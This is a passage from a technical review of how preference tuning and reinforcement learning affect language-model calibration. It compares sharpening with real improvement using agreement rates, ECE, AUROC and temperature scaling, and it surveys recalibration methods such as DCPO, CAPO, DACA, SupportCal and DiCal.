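The simplest remedy is to add a calibration penalty to the reward. RLCR, for example, has the model state its confidence and subtracts a Brier score from the reward. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.515 to 0.224, but accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 40.0 per cent for GRPO. They attribute the lower accuracy to a conflict between accuracy and calibration. When a model is overconfident, a change that favours confident responses tends to raise accuracy, but the calibration penalty favours the opposite change.

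The paper's own method, DCPO, trains correctness and calibration separately. The model writes its solution and then states its confidence. One reward, for correctness, applies only to the solution's tokens, and another applies only to the confidence's tokens. The second reward depends on how close the stated confidence is to a target, which is a weighted average of the solution's correctness (1 or 0) and the fraction of solutions in its group that are correct. With equal weights and six of eight solutions correct, the target would be 0.875 for a correct solution and 0.375 for an incorrect one.

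The group average matters because absolute distance does not reward honest probabilities when the target is 0 or 1. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time, stating 0.6 gives an average distance of 0.48, but always stating 1 gives 0.40. Using the group's accuracy as the target removes this incentive to exaggerate.

DCPO reached an ECE of 0.128 with 60.8 per cent accuracy, about the same as GRPO's accuracy. It corrects the model's stated confidence but doesn't correct how the model samples. DCPO still rewards the solution's tokens only for correctness, so the samples may agree with each other as much as they do after GRPO.

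CAPO, the method that Wang, Lou and colleagues propose, does take the solutions' probabilities into account. It compares every right solution in a group with every wrong one and gives the most weight to pairs in which the wrong solution has the higher average log-probability. With their setting for the 7B model, a pair gets a relative weight of 0.73 if the right solution's average log-probability is 0.5 below the wrong one's, and 0.27 if it is 0.5 above. CAPO also ignores right solutions that are very improbable under the base model, since they may be lucky guesses, and wrong solutions that are very probable under it, since they may contain only a small mistake.

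On AIME 2025, the 7B model's discrimination was 0.79 with CAPO and 0.54 with GRPO, and its accuracy with CAPO was at least as high. When the researchers used the models' probabilities to help choose among sampled answers to AIME problems, CAPO was right 38.3 per cent of the time and GRPO 33.3 per cent. But CAPO improves only how well the model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and a model that ranks them well can still be overconfident.

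### Entropy minimisation and temperature

Entropy minimisation trains a model to be more certain of each token it writes, without using any information about which answers are right. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way for ten steps on a single unlabelled problem. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose from 53.0 to 78.8 per cent, similar to that of several models trained with RLVR on thousands of problems. A gain of this size can therefore come from concentrating probability alone.

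The gain depends on what the model can already do. Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four benchmarks rose only from 23.6 to 24.3 per cent. Results varied between random seeds, sometimes by a factor of two, and the best scores came from selected runs. After about ten steps, accuracy fell as entropy kept falling.

When Gao and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, models trained by entropy minimisation became less accurate, while RL-trained models often became more accurate. Sharpening alone would produce the drop in accuracy, because a higher temperature reverses the sharpening and makes unlikely tokens more probable again. Gao and colleagues suggest that RL instead promotes some tokens that the base model ranked low. These tokens may end up in the middle of the ranking, where a higher temperature makes them easier to sample.

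That explanation is a hypothesis, but it fits the disagreements between base and GRPO models on AIME. RL after entropy minimisation also improved accuracy, whereas entropy minimisation after RL reduced it, from 44.1 to 39.1 per cent for one model. If RL had only sharpened the model, a little more sharpening might have been harmless, though it could also have sharpened the model too much.

### Stated confidence in reasoning models

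Reasoning may make models' stated confidence better calibrated even when it makes their errors more alike. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to behaviour such as trying alternatives and backtracking, which lets a model adjust its confidence as it works.

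However, Althoubi cites a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues in which reasoning models became more overconfident as they reasoned more deeply. And in the Qwen3-8B results above, stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones after GRPO.

Stated confidence and agreement can diverge. A model states its confidence within a single response, with its reasoning already in context, so the number can reflect a doubtful assumption or a failed check. Agreement depends only on the final answers of separate responses. If every response relies on the same doubtful assumption, they will all reach the same answer, even if each one states low confidence.

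Suppose a model gives the same answer in every sample for each of 100 questions, always says it is 60 per cent sure, and is right on 60 of them. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its agreement rate of 1 is too high by 0.4. Conversely, if a model gives six different answers in ten samples and says it is 95 per cent sure each time, the disagreement is a better warning that it may be wrong.

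## Which measurements tell better calibration from sharpening?

Telling better calibration from sharpening requires labelled questions and many samples from both the tuned model and the checkpoint from just before preference tuning. No single measurement is enough, because one round of training can make a model sharper, more accurate and worse calibrated at the same time. Eight measurements on the same questions help separate these effects. The 100-question example, with its sharpened model and its improved one, shows the results several of these measurements would give.

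### Make the agreement rates comparable

A fair comparison uses the same questions, temperature, length limit, number of samples and method of grouping answers for both models. If the options on multiple-choice questions are shuffled between samples, a model's habit of choosing one letter won't count as agreement.

Taking more samples can by itself create an apparent improvement. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how well the majority share ranked right answers above wrong ones for three reasoning models. On maths, its AUROC averaged 0.71 with two samples, 0.76 with five and 0.79 with eight. Comparing two samples from the earlier model with eight from the tuned one would therefore show a gain of 0.08 even if the models were identical.

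Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, studied how many samples are enough, using models that answer questions about medical images. They took 100 samples per question from the smaller models and 20 from the largest, then simulated smaller batches. If 80 of 100 samples gave the most common answer, each simulated sample had an 80 per cent chance of giving it. Calibration error fell and AUROC rose as the batches grew, and results hardly varied between simulations once batches reached 20 samples. They conclude that 10 to 20 samples are enough.

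That is reasonable for agreement with a fixed answer but too optimistic for the majority share. A model that guesses at random among four options matches a fixed greedy answer in 25 per cent of its samples and is right 25 per cent of the time. But the majority share of ten samples averages 0.42, because the majority answer is whichever one came up most often by chance, so the model would look overconfident by 0.17. The simulation misses this bias because it fixes the majority answer in advance. The bias is largest when answers are widely spread, so it inflates the earlier model's figure more than the tuned model's and makes the rise after tuning look smaller.

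Comparing samples with a separately generated greedy answer avoids the problem. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* does this by fixing one answer as an anchor and checking new samples against it, so each check is an unbiased observation of the agreement rate.

The simulation also treats 20 matching samples out of 20 as certainty. An answer with a true share of 0.95 will appear in all 20 samples 36 per cent of the time. Tuned models often show near-full agreement, so comparing them in that range takes more than 20 samples.

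Even an unbiased agreement rate is noisy, and the noise inflates ECE. The original model in the 100-question example is perfectly calibrated, but with ten samples per question, its ECE would be about 0.06 instead of 0 if each possible agreement rate formed its own group. The sharpened model's ECE would be about 0.11 instead of 0.09. The calibration gap doesn't have this bias, because errors in the agreement rates cancel on average.

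Drawing more samples reduces sampling noise but doesn't correct the model's mistakes. In one comparison in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), a version of the Brier score for sample agreement improved from 0.123 with five samples to 0.105 with 20. Such gains level off, and *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) proves that the vote among samples converges exponentially fast to the model's most probable answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

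The grader needs checking too. Byun and colleagues used a small language model to judge whether two answers meant the same thing and whether an answer matched the reference. An expert reviewed 125 of its correctness judgements, many chosen because larger models disagreed about them. The small model accepted only 75 per cent of the answers that the expert accepted. A grader that is too strict lowers measured accuracy and puts answers with the same meaning into different groups. Since preference tuning changes style, the grader's strictness may affect the two models differently, so the check should cover answers from both.

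### Plot confidence against accuracy

The table applies three kinds of measurement to the 100-question example, using exact probabilities.

| Measurement | Original | Sharpened | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Greedy answers right | 75 | 75 | 84 |
| Calibration gap | 0 | +0.09 | 0 |
| Mean agreement, right answers | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Mean agreement, wrong answers | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
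| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

A reliability diagram shows more if each group contains the same questions before and after tuning. One way to do this is to group the questions by the earlier model's agreement rate, then plot each group's confidence and accuracy under both models. Sharpening moves a group to the right, because confidence rises and accuracy doesn't. In the sharpened model, the easy questions move from a confidence of 0.90 to 0.99 but stay at 90 per cent accuracy. In the improved model, their accuracy also rises to 99 per cent, so they stay on the diagonal.

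If questions are grouped by noisy agreement rates, the top group will include some whose samples agreed by chance, and their agreement will tend to be lower in a fresh batch. One batch of samples should therefore be used to form the groups and another to measure agreement.

If the earlier model was underconfident, the same move brings its curve closer to the diagonal, so the tuned model's diagram alone doesn't show whether tuning corrected the model's confidence or improved its knowledge.

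Overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others in the calibration gap. Byun and colleagues found that InternVL3-38B had a gap of only 0.05 on yes-or-no questions from one dataset but an ECE of 0.11. They also point out that when most confidences are near 1, grouping answers by equal ranges of confidence leaves the lower groups almost empty. Groups with equal numbers of questions are more reliable in that case and are often necessary for tuned models.

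A small question set makes ECE both larger and less stable. *The Confidence Trap* shows this on a dataset of 771 sentences.

The 2026 paper averages ECE over 100 random subsets at each of several sizes. The mean ECE was 0.263 with 50 sentences (standard deviation 0.038) and 0.240 with 500 (standard deviation 0.008). The 0.008 understates the noise at that size, because subsets of 500 drawn from 771 sentences overlap heavily. With 100 sentences the standard deviation was 0.026, so a change of 0.09 would probably be distinguishable from noise, but a change of 0.03 would not.

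### Split the rise by right and wrong answers

If tuning only sharpens, agreement rises on wrong greedy answers as well as right ones. In the sharpened model, it rises by about 0.09 on both, from 0.78 to 0.87 on right answers and from 0.66 to 0.75 on wrong ones. If the model had learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, agreement would rise on the right answers and fall on the wrong ones.

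The improved model appears to lie in between only because the set of questions it gets wrong has changed. Its agreement rose by 0.09 on right answers and by 0.04 on wrong ones. If the model lost none of its right answers, nine questions moved from wrong to right, and their original agreement averaged 0.75. On the 16 questions that stayed wrong, agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.70, which is also a rise of 0.09.

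It is therefore better to track four groups of questions: right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, and right then wrong. The sharpened model has no questions in the last two groups, because tempering never changes which of two answers is more likely. The improved model has nine questions that went from wrong to right, which distinguishes it from the sharpened model. Falling agreement on answers that stay wrong would be stronger evidence against mere sharpening, since sharpening by tempering can't lower agreement when there are only two possible answers.

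Differences in starting agreement can also make sharpening look like better calibration. If there are two possible answers, squaring their probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises an agreement rate of 0.55 by 0.05, one of 0.75 by 0.15 and one of 0.99 by 0.01. So if right answers mostly start at 0.75 and wrong ones at 0.55, sharpening alone will raise agreement more for the right answers. Comparing right and wrong answers that started with similar agreement removes most of this effect.

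### Compare how well agreement ranks answers

When questions have two possible answers, tempering the answer distribution doesn't change how the questions rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. It is 0.70 for both the original and the sharpened model, and 0.77 for the improved one. With more possible answers, tempering can change the ranking, so a small change in AUROC is compatible with pure sharpening. An unchanged AUROC doesn't prove sharpening, because a model can gain accuracy without ranking its answers any better.

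The Brier score's resolution term falls slightly in the improved model, but so does the uncertainty term, which is resolution's maximum possible value. As a share of uncertainty, resolution rises from 12 to 16 per cent, in line with AUROC.

Finite samples can make sharpening look like a loss of discrimination. Take two questions with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8. With ten samples each, the first shows higher agreement 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Raising the probabilities to the fourth power turns the confidences into 0.9998 and 0.996. Exact probabilities would still rank the questions correctly, but nearly every batch of ten samples is now unanimous, so the figure drops to 52 per cent. Byun and colleagues report an extreme case in which Qwen3-VL-32B, on yes-or-no questions from one dataset, had an average confidence of 1.000 over 20 samples, an accuracy of 0.803 and an AUROC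 of 0.500. Token probabilities, where the developer provides them, can show whether the model still ranks questions that tie on sample agreement.

Ranking and calibration need separate figures, because the signal with the better ECE can be the less useful one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared agreement among ten samples with recalibrated stated confidence on 842 questions:

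| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of agreement, mainly because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28 per cent. In nine of the ten settings it never went above 0.5. Agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better and had the better Brier score, despite its coarse scale.

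*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured how well 12 scores pick out low-quality outputs before and after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, on six models and three tasks. The ranking got worse in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. This near-even split may partly arise because higher values mean more confidence for some scores and less for others. For one model on one task, the reported value was +0.63 for average token probability and −0.64 for average token entropy. Entropy is normally low when probability is high, so the two should move together once both scores are set up so that higher means more confident. The count is therefore weak evidence that tuning is as likely to improve ranking as to harm it.

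### Cool the earlier model to the same agreement

Researchers can compare tuning directly with sharpening by lowering the earlier model's temperature until its average agreement matches the tuned model's. They can find that temperature on one set of questions, then compare the models' accuracy, reliability diagrams and AUROC on another.

In the 100-question example, the original model at a temperature of 0.5 is identical to the sharpened model, and the improved model still has higher accuracy and lower ECE. If a tuned model does no better on any of these measures than the original model at a lower temperature, lowering the temperature would have achieved as much as the training.

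Without this step, a sharper distribution can be mistaken for a better model when sampled answers are scored. If training squares a model's next-token probabilities and rescales them, sampling the new model at temperature 0.8 is the same as sampling the old one at 0.4. The new model's samples will usually score higher because they differ less often from the greedy answer. In the example, the improved model's samples are right 77 per cent of the time and the original's 67 per cent. Lowering the original's temperature until its samples match its greedy answers as often as the improved model's do raises its accuracy to 71 per cent, which cuts the difference from about ten points to six.

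Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Entropy Regularization*, describe this confound in their results. They trained Qwen2.5 models on worked solutions and added a penalty for spreading probability over many tokens. This is supervised fine-tuning rather than preference tuning, but the penalty is meant to sharpen the model. The table shows the per cent correct after training without the penalty and with the best penalty strength.

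| Benchmark | Greedy answers | Samples at temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 49.1 → 58.2 | 38.3 → 57.3 |
| MBPP (programming) | 52.7 → 57.1 | 42.2 → 52.4 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 42.0 → 47.2 | 37.0 → 46.8 |

The gains are about twice as large for sampled answers as for greedy ones. Dhanakshirur and colleagues suggest that the penalty may remove probability from wrong outputs, or may just make the model behave as if it were sampled at a lower temperature. A comparison at one fixed temperature can't distinguish between these explanations, so they give the greedy results more weight, since changing the temperature never changes which token ranks first.

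Changing the temperature doesn't affect greedy accuracy, but other ways of concentrating probability can. The penalty contains no information about which answers are right, yet it raised greedy accuracy on GSM8K by nine points over the same training without it. When the models learned to give only the final number, the penalty didn't reliably help, and large values did harm. Concentrating probability therefore seems to have helped the model stay on a sound line of reasoning when it wrote out its solution. A rise in greedy accuracy can't be explained by colder sampling alone, but it doesn't show that the model has learned new facts.

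Even when the tuned and cooled models have the same average agreement, they can differ on individual questions. For example, tuning might make a model far more consistent on history but leave it unchanged on arithmetic, while cooling makes it slightly more consistent on both. Plotting both models' agreement rates for each question would show this. For long answers, lowering the token temperature may also fail to reproduce sharpening of whole responses or final answers. A difference between the two models would therefore show that training did more than lower the temperature, but it wouldn't show that calibration improved.

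### Refit a single temperature

The reverse test starts from the tuned model. It fits a single temperature to the model's answer probabilities by minimising log loss on half of the labelled questions, then measures calibration on the other half. If tuning only tempered a calibrated model, one temperature above 1 should remove nearly all the miscalibration. For the sharpened model, a temperature of 2 lowers the ECE from 0.09 to 0. The improved model needs no change. In a real case, Kadavath and colleagues successfully refit their RLHF models with a temperature of 2.5.

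A single temperature can't fully correct uneven sharpening. Suppose tuning squares the probabilities on the easy questions and leaves those on the hard ones unchanged. The best single temperature is then about 1.95, which corrects confidence on the easy questions but lowers it on the hard ones from 0.60 to 0.55, even though their accuracy is still 60 per cent.

Fitting a temperature to the earlier model as well shows whether it was underconfident. If the best temperature rose from 0.5 to 1, the tuning corrected underconfidence. If it rose from 1 to 2, the same amount of sharpening made the model overconfident.

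A good refit shows the shape of the miscalibration but doesn't identify its cause, because a model that learned a great deal and also became too confident might be just as easy to repair as one that was only sharpened. More flexible adjustments are even less informative. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the confidence scores. On open-ended questions, it cut the calibration error of Qwen3-VL-8B's agreement rates from 0.40 to 0.10, but the AUROC of those rates stayed at 0.643.

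When every sampled answer matches the greedy answer, a refit based on those samples leaves the agreement rate at 1 at any temperature, because the samples contain no other answer to assign probability to. The refit then needs token probabilities or new samples drawn at a higher temperature.

### Separate entropy from the probability of the right answer

A fall in entropy shows that a model's answers have become more concentrated. The change in the probability of the right answer shows whether they have shifted toward it. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, report the two separately. They fine-tuned seven models on Arabic reading questions with four options, then tested them in six other languages. They also tested how letting the original models reason before answering affected the results. Neither change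 is preference tuning, but the results show how the two measures can diverge. Entropy is in bits, with a maximum of 2, and accuracy is in percentage points.

| Model | Change made | Entropy | Probability of right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Fine-tuning | −0.34 | +0.29 | +33.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Fine-tuning | −0.19 | +0.05 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Fine-tuning | +0.42 | −0.01 | +1.3 |
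| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Reasoning | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.7 |

GPT-OSS-120B moved a great deal of probability onto right answers. DeepSeek-V3.1's probabilities became more concentrated by almost as much, with hardly any benefit, but its reasoning often stated the answer just before the measurement, which would make the next token nearly certain anyway. A model can also improve while its probabilities become more spread out. On questions in Amharic, GPT-OSS-120B's entropy rose by 0.18 while the probability of the right answer rose by 0.12.

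Small rises in the probability of the right answer, such as Qwen3-8B-Base's, are ambiguous because sharpening also produces them. In the 100-question example, both tuned models have an entropy of 0.34 nats, down from 0.50. The right answer's average probability rises from 0.67 to 0.71 in the sharpened model and to 0.77 in the improved one. Log loss separates the two models more clearly, since it rises in the sharpened model but falls from 0.50 to 0.34 in the improved one. It has to be calculated from the model's own probabilities rather than from each answer's share of the samples, because a right answer that was never sampled would have a share of zero and an infinite loss.

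Entropy estimates from a few samples are too low. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) gives the standard approximation for the shortfall, (r − 1)/2n in natural units, where r is the number of possible answers and n the number of samples. With ten samples, the shortfall is about 0.05 for two possible answers and 0.4 for nine, though the formula is rough for so few samples. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) finds that semantic entropy is also underestimated at typical sample counts. The model before tuning usually has more distinct answers, so its entropy is underestimated more, and the drop after tuning looks smaller than it is. *SENECA* (2026) proposes a small-sample estimator that corrects for unseen answers, and reports better accuracy than existing estimators in simulations on 72 distributions.

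### Use tasks with a known distribution

Some prompts call for a correct distribution rather than a single correct answer. If a prompt asks for a coin flip that gives heads 70 per cent of the time, a model that follows it has an agreement rate of 0.7, and any increase is an error. Squaring the probabilities would produce heads 84 per cent of the time. Tasks like this need no labelled answers because the prompt determines the correct agreement rate.

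*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses such tasks in a study of 14 models. It defines validity as the total probability of valid responses. Diversity is the exponential of the entropy among valid responses, divided by the number of valid responses, so it equals 1 when all valid responses are equally likely. If a model asked for a random digit gives 7 half the time and splits the rest evenly over the other nine digits, its validity is 1 and its diversity is 0.6.

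Measuring order calibration and shape calibration separately distinguishes two faults that reduce diversity. A model has good order calibration if it ranks valid tokens above invalid ones, and good shape calibration if it spreads probability suitably over the valid tokens instead of favouring a few. Tempering next-token probabilities changes their shape but never their order. If tuning damages only the shape, sharpening can explain the damage. If a tuned model ranks valid tokens below invalid ones where the earlier model did not, training did more than sharpen the distribution.

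To separate the faults, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built a cutoff that kept as many top-ranked tokens at each step as there were valid tokens, without using which tokens were valid. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name a random US state, this cutoff combined with a suitable temperature reached full validity and full diversity, so the model had ranked all the valid tokens first and only the shape of its distribution was wrong. The cutoff did less well on random digits, which suggests that the order was also faulty there.

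Raising the temperature alone worked poorly because it made rare valid answers more likely but also moved probability to a very large number of invalid tokens. The tradeoff worsened with length, since each step with several valid continuations adds a further loss. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, for a model whose token probabilities fall off geometrically, keeping validity nearly perfect limits diversity to about half its previous value at each such step. A higher temperature therefore may not restore the earlier model's variety, even if sharpening reduced it.

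Open-ended writing has no list of valid responses, so the study estimated which next tokens were valid at a point in a story. It tried possible tokens far down Qwen3.5-35B's ranking, completed the text greedily from each, and had another model judge the result. Well below the top of the ranking, valid and invalid tokens were mixed. Larger models were only slightly better at ranking valid tokens above invalid ones. These results depend on the judge model, and the study does not establish how much each stage of training contributes.

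Training can also teach a model to follow a stated distribution. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models to produce single random numbers from named distributions. They used two versions of the training, one based on the exact probability of each next token and the other on numbers drawn from the target distribution. They tested both on 12 kinds of distribution absent from training, with 1,000 samples per prompt. The distance between the samples and the target typically fell by a factor of two to four.

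No sampling temperature made the original models match the fine-tuned ones in both validity and fit. Even when Baldelli and colleagues chose the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, only the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, beat both of its fine-tuned versions. Too low a temperature therefore doesn't fully explain the original models' errors.

The training carried over to requests such as naming a random city. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B put 90 per cent of its probability on an average of 3.5 first tokens, and the two fine-tuned versions spread it over 536 and 194. The share of distinct answers rose in eight of the 12 models but fell in both Llama models and in Qwen3-0.6B. Performance on grade-school maths dropped substantially overall.

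Success on these tasks is not evidence that a model is calibrated about facts. A model can simulate a biased coin perfectly and still be overconfident about dates, because the prompt states the coin's probabilities, while the model has to judge its own chance of being right about a date. Tasks with known distributions are best for detecting unwanted concentration, but measuring calibration about facts still requires labelled questions.

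### Reading the results together

The combination of results matters more than any one of them. In the table, "cooled" means the earlier model sampled at the temperature where its agreement matches the tuned model's. Pass@k can't replace these comparisons, because it ignores how often a model repeats the same wrong answer.

| Results after agreement rises | Conclusion they support |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and AUROC unchanged, gap goes from zero to positive, tuned model matches the cooled one | Sharpening damaged calibration |
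| Accuracy and AUROC unchanged, gap goes from negative to near zero, tuned model matches the cooled one | Sharpening corrected underconfidence |
| Accuracy rises as much as agreement, reliability stays good, tuned model beats the cooled one | The model improved and stayed calibrated |
| Accuracy rises but agreement rises more, gap becomes positive | The model improved and also became overconfident |
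| Agreement rises on right answers and falls on those that stay wrong, AUROC rises | Agreement became a better guide to correctness, whatever happened to calibration |
| ECE falls because accuracy rises, but AUROC falls too | Average calibration improved and ranking got worse |
| Gap near zero, but large errors of opposite sign in different groups | Calibration is poor and the average hides it |
| AUROC falls with sampled answers but not with exact probabilities | Ties at full agreement, not a loss of information |
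| Many greedy answers change, accuracy does not | More than token tempering, but no evidence of learning |
| Exact wording agrees more, meaning does not | More uniform style |
| Diversity falls on random choices, valid options still rank first | Unwanted sharpening on those tasks, with factual calibration still untested |

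## Can agreement be made a usable confidence signal again after tuning?

Agreement can become a usable confidence signal again if the tuned model is still right more often when its samples agree more. Rescaling can then turn each agreement rate into an accurate confidence. If the samples are unanimous on right and wrong answers alike, the agreement rate is the same for every question, and no function of it can separate right answers from wrong ones.

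Suppose two tuned models each answer 100 questions, with ten samples per question to compare with the greedy answer. Both get 75 questions right.

| Model | Samples matching the greedy answer | Questions | Right greedy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 of 10 | 50 | 45 |
| | 7 of 10 | 50 | 30 |
| Second | 10 of 10 | 100 | 75 |

The first model's accuracy is 0.9 when its agreement rate is 1 and 0.6 when the rate is 0.7, so its ECE is 0.10. With an answer key, we can correct this by reporting 0.9 instead of 1 and 0.6 instead of 0.7, which lowers the ECE to zero and keeps the AUROC at 0.70. The best correction for the second model, which also requires an answer key, is to report 0.75 every time. This gives an ECE of zero too, but the AUROC is 0.5, so the score doesn't help decide which answers to check.

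The second model's uncertainty may still be recoverable, because ten samples can all match even when the answer's probability is below 1. Suppose the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9998 on one two-option question and 0.996 on another. Ten samples will nearly always match on both. At a temperature of 4, the probabilities fall to about 0.9 and 0.8, and the chance of ten matching samples falls to about 35 and 11 per cent. The model can still return its greedy answer, so using hotter samples to measure confidence doesn't reduce accuracy. But if tuning pushed both probabilities to 0.9998, changing the temperature can't restore the difference.

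### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling chooses the temperature that minimises log loss on questions with known answers. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, tested its effect on agreement. For each of three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, they fitted one temperature to the tokens of reference answers, drew ten samples per question at that temperature and grouped them by meaning.

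The table shows how well semantic entropy, computed from each group's share of the samples, predicted whether Qwen2.5 7B's greedy answer was right (AUROC).

| Sampling temperature | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.755 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.749 | 0.653 |
| Fitted, different for each token | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.575 |
| Fitted, the same for all tokens | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.707 |

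Rescaling the old agreement rates could not have raised AUROC, because it leaves the ranking of the questions unchanged. Drawing new samples at a different temperature can raise it, because the change spreads the answers more on some questions than on others. Calibration also improved on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes a passage containing the answer, the models were already well calibrated.

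*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds a small network that predicts a temperature for each token from the model's internal state. Training rewards confidence when the model's top token is right and an even spread of probability over the vocabulary when it is wrong. For Llama 2 7B Chat, this lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.298 to 0.125, compared with 0.270 for a single temperature. On TriviaQA, the ECE fell from 0.221 to 0.069, compared with 0.187 for a single temperature.

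The two papers disagree about which version is better, and both attribute the other version's weakness to filler words. Xie, Chen and colleagues argue that few tokens in a response carry the answer, so a single temperature is fitted mostly to the rest. Lamb and colleagues argue that the more flexible method overfits to filler. The training data may explain the difference, since Xie, Chen and colleagues fitted both versions to general instructions with long responses, whereas Lamb and colleagues used short answers from the dataset they were testing. The papers also measured different things. For free-form answers, Xie, Chen and colleagues used the average token probability of a single response as the confidence.

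A temperature fitted on one kind of question can worsen calibration on another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted temperatures on general instructions and tested them on multiple-choice exams. ECE rose from 0.178 to 0.251 for a preference-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna 7B, but fell for the other two models. With a temperature fitted on the exam questions, the Llama model's ECE was 0.022. We would expect this if answers with a confidence of 0.9 were right 80 per cent of the time on one dataset and 50 per cent on another, because no single temperature can correct both.

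### Using the base model as a reference

Base models are often well calibrated when they answer directly, so a developer without labelled questions can fit the tuned model's temperature to the base model's probabilities. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, found that doing this on every question makes the tuned model underconfident. Questions on which the two models prefer different answers cause this underconfidence.

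Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, while the tuned model gives B 0.95. The base model's 0.6 is an estimate of how often A is right, so it isn't a suitable confidence for B. No temperature can make the tuned model prefer A, so the closest it can get to the base model's distribution is an even split, which takes an infinite temperature. Luo, Wang and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's answer less than an even share of the probability. That is true with two options, but with more, the best temperature can be finite if the base model favours the tuned model's second choice.

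The method, DACA, fits the temperature only on questions where the tuned model and a reference model choose the same answer. It cut Gemma 3 12B's ECE on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086, slightly lower than the 0.098 from a temperature fitted with labels. The reference doesn't have to be the tuned model's own base. With Gemma 3 12B's base model as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070.

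Leaving out every disagreement can cause the opposite error. Suppose a tuned model has a confidence of 0.95 on every question:

| | Share of questions | Base model's probability for the tuned answer | Accuracy of the tuned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 70% | 0.8 | 80% |
| Different answers | 30% | 0.3 | 60% |

Overall accuracy is 74 per cent. Fitting only the first row gives a confidence of 0.80, which is too high, and fitting both rows equally gives 0.65, which is too low. Giving each disagreement about a third of the weight of an agreement would produce 0.74, but calculating that weight requires labels.

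*SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights without labels. For each disagreement, it divides the base model's probability for the tuned answer by its probability for its own top answer. In the example, with two options, this would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. It then multiplies this ratio by the average of the same ratio in other base models of similar size, so a disagreement gets more weight if several base models give the tuned answer a relatively high probability. Disagreements are common enough to matter. The median pair of models gave different answers to 29 per cent of medical questions and 47 per cent of maths questions.

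DiCal, first called Dual-Align, uses the disagreements differently. In *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) read out a provisional prediction from each layer of both models. When the models' final answers matched, these predictions stayed close throughout and the tuned model was mainly too confident at the end, which they call confidence drift. When the final answers differed, the predictions split sharply at an intermediate layer, which they call process drift.

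The sharper the split on a question, the less weight DiCal gives to matching the final probabilities and the more it gives to matching the base model in how evenly support for the chosen answer is spread over the layers after the split. DiCal then picks the single temperature that best meets both aims across all the questions. Luo, Wang and colleagues describe this as aligning the inference process, but the method only sets that temperature and doesn't change the model's computation.

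The table gives the ECE of some tuned models from each paper. SupportCal's figures are for medical questions and include two extra base models as references.

| Method | Tuned model | Before | DACA | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCal | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| DiCal | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| DiCal | Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |
| SupportCal | Llama 3 8B | 0.231 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
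| SupportCal | Gemma 3 4B | 0.504 | 0.092 | 0.029 |
| SupportCal | Gemma 3 27B | 0.301 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

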